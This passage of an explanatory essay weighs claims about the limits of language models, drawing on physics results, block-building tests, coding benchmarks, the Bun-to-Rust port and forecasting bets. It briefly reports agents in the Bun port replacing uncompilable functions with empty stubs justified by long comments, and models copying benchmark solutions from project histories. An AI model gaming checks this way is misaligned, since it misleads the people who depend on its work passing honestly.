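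GPT-5 did best in the original tests, averaging roughly 5 percent, or about 10 percent when it could write and run code. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 9 percent without tools that November. These models are now several generations old, so their scores mainly show how much harder such projects were for models in 2025 than textbook exercises. Physicists chose the questions and made sure that each had a definite answer, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find a question worth studying.

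A result from February 2026 shows more clearly how people and models can divide the work. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists describe a particle collision with a scattering amplitude, a quantity that determines how likely each outcome is. Each gluon has a helicity, which is positive or negative depending on how it spins relative to its motion. According to a standard textbook argument, if one gluon has negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity, the simplest part of the amplitude is zero.

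Physicists from the Institute for Advanced Study, Vanderbilt, Cambridge and Harvard, working with OpenAI, found that the argument fails for special arrangements of the gluons' momenta. They worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very complicated expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern, and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI system based on GPT-5.2 then produced a proof in about 12 hours, which the physicists checked with established methods.

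The model therefore contributed the general formula and a proof, both of which are real research. People chose the problem, recognised the gap in the textbook argument, and calculated the first cases. The special arrangements require complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so no ordinary experiment could observe them. The work took place within existing theory, so it doesn't answer Zahavy's objection. Manipulating a known law also doesn't necessarily show that a model could discover one from data, an ability other researchers have tested with orbits and taxi routes.

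### Building with blocks

To act in the world, a system has to use what it knows as events unfold and find out what it doesn't know. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, 2026) describes tests of this with BuilderBench, a set of more than 50 construction tasks in a physics simulation. The system controls a robot arm and has to build a given structure out of cubes. It receives the cubes' positions as numbers and can choose ready-made actions, such as picking up a cube and placing it at certain coordinates, so it doesn't have to guide every movement of the arm.

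In March 2026, systems based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash failed the hard tasks, though they placed some of the blocks correctly. Ghugare and colleagues looked closely at Claude, which had three attempts at each structure and, between attempts, wrote itself a summary of what it had learned.

One task was to build a T by resting two cubes side by side on top of a third. Each cube is 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube is 2 centimetres from the middle of the lower cube, exactly above the lower cube's edge. The first cube Claude placed there slid off. The solution is to turn the lower cube by 45 degrees, so that its corners reach 2.8 centimetres from the middle, far enough to support both upper cubes. In its summary, Claude correctly identified the narrow support, but it planned to put both cubes in place quickly, hoping they would steady each other.

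In another task, two cubes had to end up one above the other in mid-air. The arm can do this by stacking them, gripping both together and lifting. Claude instead suggested that an invisible base might hold them up, even though the cubes had ended up on the ground in its first attempt. In a third task, it kept trying to put cubes in occupied positions, even though it had all the coordinates.

These failures are different from the one LeCun predicted in 2022. Claude and the other models solved easier tasks with up to nine cubes, and Ghugare and colleagues think the models probably know Newton's laws. They think the models failed mainly because they explored too little. The models nearly always chose the action that seemed most likely to finish the task immediately, and rarely tried something just to see what would happen. A child playing with the same blocks might turn one by accident and discover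 the solution to the T.

This fits Pearl's point that some questions need experiments, but the models were free to experiment and mostly didn't. Ghugare and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a tiny part of the possible approaches, and that improved robotic systems, models trained on images and actions, or reinforcement learning might do better. The tests took place in the same month that Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a system also has to explore to learn the rules. Scores on those games had risen so much by September that it would be rash to assume newer models would fail at the blocks in the same way.

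### Robots and cars

A simulation supplies the position of every block, but a real robot has to work it out from camera images, and its grip can slip. LeCun has long used everyday physical tasks to argue that AI is missing something basic. In the 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann Lecun*, he said that machines can't learn to drive in 20 hours, or to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as any ten-year-old can.

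He made much the same argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report, he said that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without any training, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. He concluded that understanding language has turned out to be easy for machines, and understanding the real world hard.

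Both observations are accurate, though driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. Waymo's cars operate only in areas the company has approved, whereas LeCun means a car that could go wherever a person could drive. The comparison with the teenager is less fair, because a teenager brings about 16 years of seeing, moving and watching traffic to those few hours of practice.

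Training on text and images can still help a robot act. In 2023, Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and pictures from the web and trained it further to output a robot arm's movements as tokens. The resulting model, RT-2, controlled the arm by predicting the next token. On tasks with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it succeeded 62 percent of the time, while an earlier system without the web training succeeded 32 percent of the time. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, using a model also trained on web text and images. The robots still made mistakes. Both projects also needed large collections of robot data, so neither shows that text alone can teach a machine to act.

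Cost is another obstacle to using general-purpose models for this. *Current Limitations of LLMs* estimates that processing an hour of high-definition video would cost about $2,160. This assumes 60 frames a second and 2,000 tokens per frame, or 432 million tokens in total, at $5 per million. A robot could manage with fewer and smaller frames, and the essayist expects prices to fall sharply.

LeCun's strongest remaining claim is about how quickly a machine can learn a new physical skill. A robot that learned to clear tables and load dishwashers in unfamiliar homes after 20 hours of practice would refute it. No robot has done so yet, including those that use world models like the ones LeCun favours, so the failure doesn't show that next-token prediction is the cause.

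## Predictions and results in programming

Predictions that language models would never write programs are harder to find than similar predictions about arithmetic or physical common sense. Someone may well have made them, but the doubts researchers published between 2020 and 2023 tend to be narrower. Claiming that a model can't program at all is very different from claiming that it can't build or maintain large software.

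### Running Java without seeing it run

In their octopus paper, Bender and Koller also imagine training a language model on all the correct Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The model has no compiler and no examples of what any program does with a given input. They then ask it to work out a program's output, and argue that it can't, however much code it was trained on, because code alone doesn't contain information about how to run it.

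This is a firm claim about what is possible, but it's hard to test because hardly any real collection of code meets its condition. Public code includes tests that pair inputs with outputs, as Bender and Koller accept, and programming tutorials often print a program next to its result. The claim is also about running programs, and a model might write useful programs without being able to run them reliably.

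### Codex and HumanEval

A year later, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI model with 12 billion parameters. They trained it to predict the next token in 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. To test it, they wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, called HumanEval, because GitHub already contained solutions to many existing problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. Software runs the function on an average of about eight tests, and the model gets credit only if the function passes them all.

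One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The first position is numbered zero, so the answer for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 is 5 + 7 = 12. Codex solved this problem in 17 percent of its attempts, compared with 90 percent for writing a function that adds one to every number in a list.

Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each. A GPT model of the same size without the extra code training solved none. Both had the same training objective, so the improvement came from the training text.

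Codex did much better with more attempts. Chen and colleagues had it write n programs for a problem and counted the number c that passed the tests. The chance that at least one of k programs passes is then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If only 2 of 200 programs work, a single attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, but a batch of 100 contains a working program 75 percent of the time. Averaged over all the problems, Codex found a solution about 70 percent of the time with 100 attempts.

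Those extra attempts are useful only if something can identify the working program. Chen and colleagues measured this with a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct functions. It solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one attempt. When it wrote 100 programs for each problem and the researchers chose the one the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5 percent. When they used the tests to choose, it solved 77.5 percent.

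In the same paper, Chen and colleagues tested Codex on problems built out of simple steps, such as making a text lower-case or removing every third character. Each additional step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, so five more steps would cut it by a factor of 32 to 243. They noted that a person who can program two such steps can program any number. Codex also had trouble with descriptions of whole systems. They expected a strong student who had finished an introductory course to solve more of HumanEval than Codex did.

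These were observations about one model, and Chen and colleagues didn't present them as limits on the method. Scores were already rising with model size. In Google's *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of points on a set of 974 programming tasks for beginners. Gary Marcus made a bolder prediction in 2022, betting that AI would not reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2029.

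Another of Codex's faults did come from its training objective. If the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt included an instruction to write correct code. The gap grew with model size. Buggy code is usually followed by more buggy code, so a better predictor is more likely to continue it that way.

### SWE-bench and its successors

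Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large existing programs. HumanEval doesn't test this skill, but SWE-bench does, using real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report or request, along with the whole project as it was before someone fixed the problem, and has to produce the change. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. In the results its creators published in October 2023, the best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the problems.

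Some of the problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which it called SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the best score on this version was 80.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable because SWE-bench Verified excludes many of the unfair problems.

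OpenAI stopped using the test at that point. It had examined 138 problems that its model o3 often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. For example, one problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that was not in the bug report, so a correct solution with any other name failed. Another problem's tests checked fixes for three bugs when the task described only one. The faulty problems come to about 82, or 16 percent of the 500 in the test. If all of them were impossible, a perfect model would score about 84 percent, and the best score was already close to that.

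Models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced a programmer's exact fix when given a few words from the bug report. Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of another fix from the problem's identification number alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its chain of thought mentioned a setting, learned from a later version of the software, that the tests required but the task didn't. Critics of next-token prediction have this kind of success in mind when they say that models recall instead of reasoning.

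OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. AI agents working with a researcher had counted 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers 249. A separate audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

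Many of the 249 broken tasks must be possible to pass, because if all of them were impossible, no model could honestly score more than 66 percent. Some have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes, and in others a model may guess the missing requirement or remember it. Some models had copied the solution from the project's record of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

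Faults in the tasks can't by themselves explain a rise of 57 points, since the tasks were just as faulty at the start. Memorised and copied answers could explain part of it. But when OpenAI recommended the test in February, it had found much less evidence of memorisation than in the older one, and no model could recite a complete fix. The scores are good evidence that models got much better at changing existing software, but not that a model scoring 80 percent is better than one scoring 75.

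### Porting Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large project, completed in May 2026, in which Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account isn't independent.

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in this had caused many crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Translating Bun into Rust took 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers about a year.

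He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and had it write the rules in a guide. Other agents worked out when each piece of data could safely be released. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Up to 64 agents worked at once in four separate copies of the project. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for bugs, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found that the new code would release the same memory twice, although it compiled and looked plausible.

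The agents wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute, but at first none of the code worked. After they had sorted out which parts of the program depended on which, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the software divided among the agents. Once the program could start, the agents ran Bun's own tests and worked through the failures in the same way.

Sumner decided to translate everything at once and change as little as possible. After that he mostly watched the agents' output. When something went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, for example, agents kept undoing one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when functions wouldn't compile, the agents replaced them with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify it, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

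Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and the new version. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. He also confirmed that the tests were running, and read much of the Rust alongside the original Zig. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original code.

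Even so, the new version had 19 known faults that the old one didn't, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, a check called "assert" always runs the code inside it. The agents translated it into a Rust check that is left out of the finished product, along with the code inside it, so a feature worked during development but failed for users. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic has used the new version in its programming tool Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy.

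Sumner's account is strong evidence against the idea that a system built on a language model can't handle large software. It is weaker evidence that such a system can design large software, because the old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and an experienced engineer who knew the old program well supervised the work. A team starting from a customer's vague request has no old program or tests to work from.

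### More code, but not much more software

Many programmers now use these tools. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI writes 29 percent of the Python functions that programmers in the United States put on GitHub. But the amount of finished software has risen much less than the amount of code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as someone types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that carry out a whole task alone.

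| What they counted | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate how well AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that it replaces very little. Suppose X is the amount of code and H the human effort spent reviewing it, both starting at 1 and counting equally. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

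Output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent.

Counts of releases can hide progress, because a release with a hundred improvements counts the same as a release with one. The Bun port, for example, involved 6,778 commits, but the new version was available only as a preview when Sumner described it in July. However, Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose overall while total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people haven't found them yet. The data don't show which, and they don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

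The effect of AI on Python packages is similarly uncertain. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that packages created after ChatGPT's release had about 13 updates in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 in 2019, before modern AI programming tools existed. Tools that test and publish software automatically may explain the rise as well as AI does.

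None of this is good evidence of a limit on what the models can do, since a model could write perfect code and still produce more of it than people have time to check. But the results are a reason not to judge an AI's ability by the number of lines it produces.

### Why code suits language models

Programming suits this kind of training unusually well. Codex was trained on code from 54 million public projects, and the records of such projects often include a bug, the discussion of it and the change that fixed it. A model trained on these records can learn from many interventions and their results, which Pearl considers essential for learning about causes.

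A programming language also has exact rules, so the same program with the same input normally gives the same output. Everything that affects the result is in the computer, where a model can read it, whereas someone repairing a boiler first has to find out what is inside.

Automatic tests may be programming's biggest advantage. They let a system make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, and developers can use them as rewards in reinforcement learning. They also stop errors from building up, since an agent can find and fix a mistake before other code depends on it. Few other fields have anything comparable, although Lean does the same job for mathematical proofs.

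However, tests only cover what somebody thought to check. Bun's 1.4 million checks missed the instruction that disappeared from the finished program. A developer can test automatically whether an app crashes, but can't learn whether anyone wants it until it has had time to attract users.

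## What the record of failed predictions shows

By 2026, several claims that language models would never do something had turned out to be false, including Bender and Koller's about "three plus five" and LeCun's about the object on the table. Models had also beaten the forecasts for competition mathematics by about three years. These successes rule out only a limit low enough to have made the models fail. They don't show that such models can learn without limit, because models with a limit just above the level that today's tests measure would have passed the same tests.

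A failed prediction can also discredit the reason behind it. LeCun thought models would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it, because no text contained that information. He was wrong about the text, which is a good reason to distrust later claims that text leaves out some everyday fact. His mistake has no bearing on his claim that machines learn physical skills too slowly, which has a different basis.

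### Marcus's prompts and Alexander's rerun

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. He took them as evidence that training on huge amounts of text, with no built-in knowledge, had failed to produce understanding, and he concluded that it was time to consider other approaches. In *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried nine of those prompts on the newest version of GPT-3.

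One prompt describes putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and ends with "the total number is". GPT-2 continued with "is five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?" The newer model wrote "three".

Alexander counted between five and seven of the nine as fixed. One of the doubtful cases was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which the model completed with "Spanish". Trenton is in New Jersey, where most people speak English, but Alexander points out that Americans rarely tell one another they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a sensible guess about what such a writer would say. When he reworded the prompt to be about the first language of someone from Trenton, the model wrote "English".

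Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published another list in August 2020, this time of GPT-3's failures. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Alexander reran six of these prompts and scored the newer version at 4.5 out of 6. In the prompt that earned half a point, a lawyer with a stained suit decides to wear a bathing suit to court, and the model went along with the plan but mentioned that this wasn't normal court attire.

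Alexander accepted that GPT might be at least one scientific revolution away from true intelligence, and he didn't claim to have proved Marcus wrong about that. A program can stop making a particular mistake without becoming intelligent. For example, ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would answer "Hello" with "Hello" even in the middle of an hour-long conversation. A programmer could easily fix that, but ELIZA would still have no real intelligence.

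In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a right answer had gone up but saw "zero qualitative change". He also passed on Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only prompts the older model got wrong, and so couldn't have noticed if the newer model did worse on others. When Davis tried the full set, he found fewer absurd answers, but the newer model also did worse on some prompts.

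Retesting only failures can make a model seem to improve when nothing has changed. Suppose a model's answers vary between attempts, and it has an even chance of getting each of 100 prompts right. A critic publishes the 50 or so it gets wrong. If someone retries those 50 on the same model, it will get about 25 right, and a reader may think the developer has fixed half its faults. The original list of GPT-3 failures had the opposite bias. Marcus and Davis disclosed that they had designed the questions to be hard and had left out any that a game running on GPT-3 answered reasonably.

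The rerun also doesn't isolate the effect of size or next-token training. Marcus identified the newer model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. The largest InstructGPT model OpenAI described had 175 billion parameters, the same as the original GPT-3.

Alexander replied again in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022). He asked why some later model shouldn't reach 100 percent if GPT-2 could solve 20 percent of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40 percent. He also gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. Nobody thinks that five-year-olds are missing the part of the brain that reasons, so a system can make silly mistakes without lacking some essential faculty. This answers the argument from mistakes well, but a rising score doesn't show that it will reach 100 percent,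 and Alexander himself was close to 50-50 on whether a model of the world would emerge from scale alone.

### The bet about pictures

Alexander had become interested in Marcus's prompts because of a bet about image generators, which in June 2022 often mixed up the parts of a description. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this. A commenter called Vitor thought a fix would require an actual world model and might be as hard as creating human-level AI.

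They bet $100 on five prompts, as Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). On 1 June 2025, the best image generator available would produce ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The essayist Gwern would decide any dispute.

After only three months, Alexander announced that he had won with pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, so Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge had his professional graders check the pictures. The graders accepted a cat in a top hat but rejected a llama because the bell on its tail wasn't clear, and a farmer in a cathedral partly because his red basketball was too orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* judged the late 2024 pictures more generously than Alexander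 did, and counted four as correct.

| Date | System | Prompts right, out of 5 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed he had won |

The terms left a lot of room for luck. A system that gets only one picture in ten right has a 65 percent chance of producing at least one correct picture in a set of ten, and a 77 percent chance of doing so for at least three of the five prompts. The final result was more convincing because ChatGPT got all five right on the first try.

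The earlier systems in the table made pictures by gradually removing random noise. OpenAI describes the image generator in ChatGPT 4o as autoregressive, so the system that settled the bet was closer to a language model than the ones that had failed. Alexander then gave it a harder prompt, for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball and reading a newspaper while a raven with a key sat on its shoulder, and it still made mistakes. The obstacle Vitor described turned out to be a matter of degree, at least up to the difficulty of the five prompts.

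### Marcus's dated bets

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as flexible and reliable as a person, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000. Marcus listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029, and he would lose if a single system could do three of them. A week later Musk hadn't replied, but other people had raised the stake to $500,000.

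Marcus made a second bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, four of them from the earlier bet. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

Neither deadline has arrived. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor judged that by the end of 2025 AI could perhaps answer questions about novels but couldn't do four of the ten tasks. The table compares the wording of the bets with the evidence up to October 2026.

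| Task | Bet | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Both | Unsettled; Marcus said in 2025 that AI couldn't do it |
| Answer questions about a new novel reliably | Both | Perhaps met, according to Taylor |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or a non-expert's requests | Both | Not shown; the much larger Bun port had an expert in charge, an old program to copy and 19 new faults |
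| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that software can check | Both | Partly; models have done this with many of their own proofs |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | 2022 | Not met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries with no invented facts | 2024 | Unsettled |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | 2024 | Partly; GPT-6 Astra did well on the simple ARC-AGI-3 games |
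| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | 2024 | Unsettled |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books | 2024 | No accepted example |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | 2024 | No accepted example |
| Make Nobel-quality discoveries that change a field | 2024 | Not clearly met; the Navier–Stokes proof solved a problem that people had already stated |

The entry on proofs is close to being met, but it is harder than it looks. Willison reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had published machine-checkable versions of ten new results, though its own model had found the proofs. A later clarification of the Brundage bet requires an AI to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics to machine-checkable form.

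Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he needs it to produce at least one prize-quality book, screenplay or discovery. Marcus could therefore win even if AI did everything on the list that an ordinary adult or a competent professional can do. He could lose the 2022 bet more easily, because AI would only have to succeed at the tasks involving films, novels and proofs. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance, but on a related question they gave a 96 percent chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030.

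Both bets are about whether any kind of AI will do certain tasks by a set date. If Marcus loses, the system that did the tasks might use methods other than next-token prediction. If he wins, AI might still do the remaining tasks a year later.

### Why the record can mislead

Well-known examples can end up in the training data of later models. Marcus raised this possibility in 2022, and nobody outside OpenAI could rule it out because the company kept its training data secret. Alexander tried to guard against it by testing the model on similar prompts of his own, which it also handled.

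Apple researchers measured a related effect in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They changed the names and numbers in problems from GSM8K, the school-level collection that Wei and colleagues used, but kept the solution method the same. Models' scores fell by 1 to 9 percentage points. So familiarity with the published problems may have helped the models, but it can't explain most of their success.

The same researchers also added details that sound relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Details like this lowered scores by up to 65 points. Even OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason using reinforcement learning, lost 17. Newer models do much better on SimpleBench,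 whose trick questions also contain distracting details. This suggests the weakness has shrunk, though SimpleBench is a different test.

Refuted claims are also easier to remember than sound ones. When a model does something that a famous scientist called impossible, people share the old quotation, but they rarely report that models still can't do something. Suppose that 40 of 100 claims turn out to be false and 60 still stand. If people retell half of the false claims but only one in 20 of the others, a reader will hear of 20 false claims and three that still stand, and may think that 87 percent were false.

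Critics also say that a task needs true intelligence, then pick another task once a larger model does it, a cycle that Alexander describes. But a new test can still be fair. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) lists simple problems that leading models got wrong, and says in advance that later success on them would be "zero evidence" of progress towards AGI. It argues that models could learn any of these problems with training, so the real worry is that they couldn't already work them out from everything else they had learned.

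It is reasonable to worry that models have seen published problems in training, but there must be some result that would count against that explanation. If models kept solving new problems of the same kind, written after their training ended, that would be evidence that they had become better at generalising. The cycle of failed predictions also results partly from how people choose tests. Researchers want tests that current models fail, so any improvement looks as if models have passed another supposed limit, even if there is a real limit they have not yet reached.

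### What the sceptics got right

Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world". In 2022 Marcus added that he would be very surprised if GPT-4 didn't have the same basic problem. He offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander refused because he agreed they could.

Models have continued to make things up. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model o3 invented facts in 33 percent of its answers to a set of questions about people, compared with 16 percent for the older o1. By the end of that year the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued hundreds of court cases in which someone submitted material that an AI had invented. Some of those cases involved careless users and weaker models, so they are a poor guide to what the best system can do, but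 they show that larger and newer models hadn't eliminated the problem.

Reliability has also remained uneven. The 2025 essay on reasoning failures describes a sliding puzzle with six tiles on a three-by-three board. Several models broke the rules by moving tiles diagonally. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, though a solver found a solution in 15. Claude didn't use a suitable algorithm when given the puzzle directly, but when the essayist first asked how to approach such puzzles in general, it described one and then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution.

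The gap between what models can sometimes do and what they can do reliably may persist even as they take on far larger projects. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years. For 90 percent reliability, it predicts a limit of more like hours or days. But no one has shown that fabrication or uneven reliability is a limit in principle, and Kalai and colleagues' argument that models could learn to abstain is a reason to think fabrication isn't one.

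Optimists have a poor record too. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Marcus reports in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* (2024) that he offered Musk a $1 million bet against this and that an investor raised the offer to $10 million, but that Musk hadn't replied. Taylor rates Musk's forecast as mostly false. She rates Marcus as correct in forecasting that no single system would do more than four of the Brundage tasks by the end of 2025.

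In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That September, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated the actual share at about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that companies put to use (*Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, 2025). Another forecaster on Taylor's list gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than nine months after the deadline.

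Most of the forecasts for 2025 that Taylor checked were too optimistic. She warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect rapid progress. Her list is therefore no more representative of all optimists than a list of famous "never" claims is of all sceptics.

### Probabilities instead of "never"

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids much of this selection problem by asking many people the same questions in advance. In 2022 it recruited 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions with the outcomes by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall.

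The forecasters underestimated AI, though. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI did win gold, so if we score these forecasts with the loss used to train language models, the superforecasters' loss is 5.4 bits and the experts' is 3.5 bits. Someone who had called it impossible, giving it a probability of zero, would have an infinite loss. A very low probability can also be a bad forecast, but a forecaster who gives one can still learn from the result.

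The underestimates seem to have continued. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was probably expecting much too little progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. This is good evidence that informed people have underestimated the speed of progress, but not that progress has no limit, since few of them had predicted a limit.

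Forecasters also change their minds in both directions. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), nearly all the tracked forecasters who revised their AGI dates during 2025 moved them later, while all who revised them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already seemed too low by early March.

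Sceptics can make forecasts like these too. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), two sceptics offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that models would meet no more than one of a list of milestones before 2026. They lost because models met the benchmark and mathematics milestones. Models did not meet the two milestones that required success in the physical world, and this mixed result fits the difference between mathematics and robotics much better than it fits a general conclusion that the sceptics were wrong.

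In 2022, Alexander gave a 66 percent chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning. He was 90 percent sure that the first AGI would derive in some important way from the methods behind GPT-3, but only 40 percent sure that it would need no change of approach beyond additions such as sensors and a longer memory for text.

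## Whether accurate prediction means the underlying laws were learned

The argument that prediction has no human-level ceiling assumes a model achieves low loss by learning what produced the text. Sceptics reply that a large collection of local rules could predict just as well and then fail on anything new. Researchers have tested this in small worlds, such as a board game and a street map, where they know exactly what there is to learn.

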